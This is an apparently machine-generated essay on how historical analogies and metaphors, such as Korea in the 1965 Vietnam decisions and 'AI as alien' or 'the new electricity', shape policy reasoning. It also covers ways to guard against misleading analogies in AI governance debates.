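Officials may use analogies to make a decision, while voters hear them afterward. In *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), the historian Ernest May argued that beliefs about what history teaches often influence American policymakers, and that policymakers usually use history badly. According to Blair and colleagues, May found that officials settle for the first comparison that comes to mind and don't test whether it fits.

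His best case is the Korean War. American military planners had concluded that South Korea had little strategic value, and in January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson left it outside the line the United States undertook to defend. Yet within days of the North's invasion that June, President Truman sent American forces. Truman's comparison with the 1930s explains this reversal better than the plans do. The invasion itself could also explain it, since an open attack that Moscow seemed to have approved was new.

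In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis argued that events affect leaders most if they lived through them, if the events came early in their adult lives, and if the consequences were great for them or their countries. The effect is stronger when leaders know few other cases. These factors have little to do with whether an event is a good guide. Jervis also complained, in a passage that Blair and colleagues quote, that people learn outcomes "without careful attention to details of causation".

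Psychologists later found something similar in everyday memory. In the three studies reported in *The least likely of times* (2005), people asked to recall any instance of an event chose one just as unusual as people asked for an unusual one. But only the first group then made extreme forecasts. The second group knew their examples were untypical and apparently allowed for that. The forecasts were about people's own feelings, so they are only loosely comparable to forecasts about war. Still, a similar mistake is likely with 1914, which comes to mind more easily than the Balkan crises that ended without a general war.

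### Korea in the Vietnam decisions

A speech that mentions an analogy is not enough to show that the analogy shaped a decision. Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) is the most careful attempt to show such influence. Khong, a political scientist, studied how President Johnson's government decided to bomb North Vietnam in February 1965 and to send large numbers of ground troops to the South in July.

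He argues that policymakers use an analogy for six tasks. They define the situation with it, judge the stakes and find a course of action. They then use it to assess each option's chance of success, its morality and its dangers. Officials in 1965 mentioned several past cases, but Khong thinks the Korean War mattered most:

| Task | What Korea implied about Vietnam |
|---|---|
| Define the situation | The communist North is attacking the South |
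| Judge the stakes | Unopposed aggression will lead to more of it |
| Find a course of action | Send American forces |
| Estimate the chance of success | Good, because South Korea survived |
| Judge the morality | The United States would be defending a victim |
| Identify the dangers | China may join in if the United States pushes too hard |

The last row comes from late 1950, when American troops approached the Chinese border and China sent its army against them.

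Sceptics object that analogies are mostly rhetoric. On this view, Johnson had already decided to fight, perhaps to contain communism or to protect himself from critics at home, and his officials mentioned Korea to make the decision sound wise.

Khong replies that Johnson and his advisers also used the Korean analogy in private meetings and memoranda, where there was no public to win over. He also asks which option the analogy would lead them to choose. The advisers had discussed everything from withdrawal to a massive air attack on the North. Johnson chose bombing that increased gradually, then a ground war confined to the South. A wish to contain communism would explain any of the options that involved fighting, while the Korean analogy explains both why he fought and why he limited the war.

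The argument from the choice of option is much stronger than the point about privacy, since an adviser in a private meeting is still trying to persuade the president. Even so, an official could have worried about China because of its location, without drawing on the Korean analogy, and the records aren't enough to fully separate the two influences.

In the US government's debate over Vietnam in 1965, George Ball, the under secretary of state, preferred to compare the war with France's defeat there in 1954. He pointed out that in Korea the United States had fought under a United Nations mandate, for a stable government, against an open invasion. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, answered with differences between the French in 1954 and the Americans in 1965. Both men made sensible points, and neither changed his mind. Perhaps they had chosen their conclusions first, or perhaps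 people who already understand a situation through one past case find reasons to dismiss the ways the two differ. Khong favours the second explanation, which he takes from psychology.

For AI, his test is hard to apply because nearly all the available analogies come from speeches, interviews and essays. When OpenAI's leaders proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, they may have got the idea from the nuclear comparison, or they may have already wanted an international body and looked for a respectable precedent. Minutes of their meetings might show which. Until historians have such records, a reader can ask whether the analogy explains any detail of the proposal that the author's known interests don't.

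### Metaphors for AI

A Rockefeller Foundation essay compares choosing a metaphor for AI to the argument in 1965 over whether Vietnam was more like Munich or Korea. The choice is much wider with AI. *AI is Like…* (2023), by Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 analogies, grouped by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for or what side effects it has. Few are historical, and most are labels such as "black box", "tool", "alien" and "stochastic parrot", a dismissive name for a system that repeats patterns without understanding them.

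Maas argues that analogies affect policy at five stages: what engineers try to build, what scholars study, what governments put on their agenda, how officials frame the problem, and how courts apply the law. Calling data "the new oil" suggests that it belongs to whoever extracts it. Comparing it to sunlight suggests that everyone should share it, and comparing it to labour suggests that the people who produce it have a claim to it. The American military treated the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of war alongside land, sea, air and space. Maas connects this with the creation of US Cyber Command.

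The military might have wanted a cyber command whatever anyone called the internet, so it is hard to tell whether the name made a difference. Khong faced the same problem. Maas also mentions that social media platforms resist being called "media companies" because the name could bring them under different rules, so in that case companies are choosing the comparison for its consequences.

An analogy is most likely to have an effect of its own in court, because judges in many countries decide new cases by their likeness to old ones. American law protects online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's developer may have some of that protection if the chatbot is like a search engine, but may be liable for its false statements if it creates content itself. Artists suing the makers of image generators have called the generators collage tools that store compressed copies of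 their work. Defenders compare the generators to an inspector who measures every picture and keeps none, and if that comparison holds, training might count as fair use.

Maas cites a 2011 experiment on how people respond to descriptions of crime. People were more inclined to recommend tougher law enforcement when the text called crime a "beast" than when it called crime a "virus", but most favoured enforcement either way. In 2014 Gerard Steen and two colleagues reported four follow-up experiments that found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement, whatever the text compared it to. That result is a reason to doubt that a phrase like "arms race" will by itself change AI policy.

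Researchers have also tested how comparisons affect people's judgments of AI, though for products rather than policy. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Pranav Khadpe and colleagues had 260 people work with what they believed was an AI assistant, but a hidden person was giving the answers. The researchers varied only the description, so that some people expected something like a toddler and others something like a trained professional. People rated the assistant more highly when the description had led them to expect less. A flattering comparison can therefore lower people's opinion of a system once they have used it.

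*From tools to thieves* (2025) asked Americans for their own metaphors for AI and collected more than 12,000 answers over a year. The metaphors people gave helped to predict how much they trusted AI, but may not have affected that trust, since someone who already distrusts AI companies has a reason to call AI a thief. A better test of the historical analogies would give everyone the same facts about AI, adding a comparison to 1914 for some people, a comparison to electricity for others and no comparison for the rest. It would then ask how likely they thought a disaster was and what governments should do.

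### Barnett's case against most analogies

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, thinks the debate about AI risk would be better with far fewer analogies. In *Against Most, But Not All, AI Risk Analogies* (2024), he accepts that an analogy can help explain an idea to someone new to it. But he objects that people also use analogies as arguments, which gives the impression that they have a credible model of how AI will behave when they don't.

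People have compared building advanced AI to the arrival of a superior alien species. That comparison makes it sound obvious that AI will have strange aims and no attachment to us. But aliens wouldn't have been trained by humans or have learned from billions of pages of human writing. Someone who wanted the opposite conclusion could compare AI to dogs, which people have bred for obedience. Neither comparison helps settle the disputed question of whether training actually gives a system the aims its developers want.

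Defenders of analogies reply that nobody starts with a good model of something this new. A comparison can help people see what to look for, even if they later drop the comparison. Some also defend using many analogies together, arguing that each draws attention to something the others miss.

These replies justify using analogies to raise questions, but Barnett is right to object to using them as answers. His objection applies to the optimists as well. "AI is the new electricity" becomes a model, rather than just sounding like one, only when researchers like Ding and Dafoe identify what delayed the effects of electricity and look for the same delays in AI.

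A historical analogy used to make a forecast can be wrong, as the comparison between the 1976 flu and the 1918 flu was. Maas writes that an analogy can't in some sense be "wrong", only more or less suitable for a purpose. That may be true when the analogy is only a label, such as "tool".

### Guards against a bad analogy

General warnings about bias have had mixed results. In Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*, the political scientist Jonathan Renshon describes two experiments. In one, people who had been told about overconfidence became less overconfident and negotiated better. In the other, making people aware of the habit of explaining others' behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances made the habit worse. More specific precautions will probably work better, though the evidence for them comes mainly from related problems.

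One safeguard is to name the analogy before stating the conclusion. Neustadt and May asked officials to separate what they knew from what they presumed for a similar reason. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes this as a way to keep analogies from being treated as answers. It probably also helps to say how typical the case is, since people in *The least likely of times* who knew their example was unusual made more moderate forecasts. But people can name an analogy only if they have noticed it, and Gilovich's students apparently hadn't. A colleague who asks "what does this remind you of?" may help more than private reflection.

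Another precaution is to find a second analogy that points the other way, since people may choose parallels for comfort, as Adam Tooze suspects. The closest test of this is *Considering the Opposite* (1984), by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston. People with strong views on the death penalty read mixed evidence about whether it deters murder, and ended up more convinced of what they already thought. Asking them to be fair and unbiased made no difference, but the effect disappeared when the researchers asked them to consider whether they would have judged each study the same way if its results had favoured the other side.

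This is encouraging, but those people were judging studies, not historical cases. In Green and Armstrong's test of structured analogies, experts forecast better when they could think of at least two cases, though perhaps only because they knew more. The second analogy also has to be serious. For someone who fears a new 1914, the Cuban missile crisis is a better second analogy than a quarrel that nobody expected to spread, because leaders in the crisis had days to decide and still avoided a war.

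Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training improved people's scores in geopolitical forecasting tournaments by 6 to 11 per cent. The training taught people to look for comparable past cases, but it also taught several other techniques, so we can't tell from the result which techniques improved the scores.

The last precaution is to write down in advance what would make you give up the analogy. The case for this precaution rests more on reasoning than on experiment. Ball and Bundy could each explain away the other's list of differences because neither had said beforehand which difference would count. Someone who compares AI companies with the armies of 1914 could have written in July 2026 that they would drop the comparison if a leading company stopped training without a promise that its rivals would do the same. After OpenAI's pause in August, they would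 have had to drop it, or at least limit it to governments.
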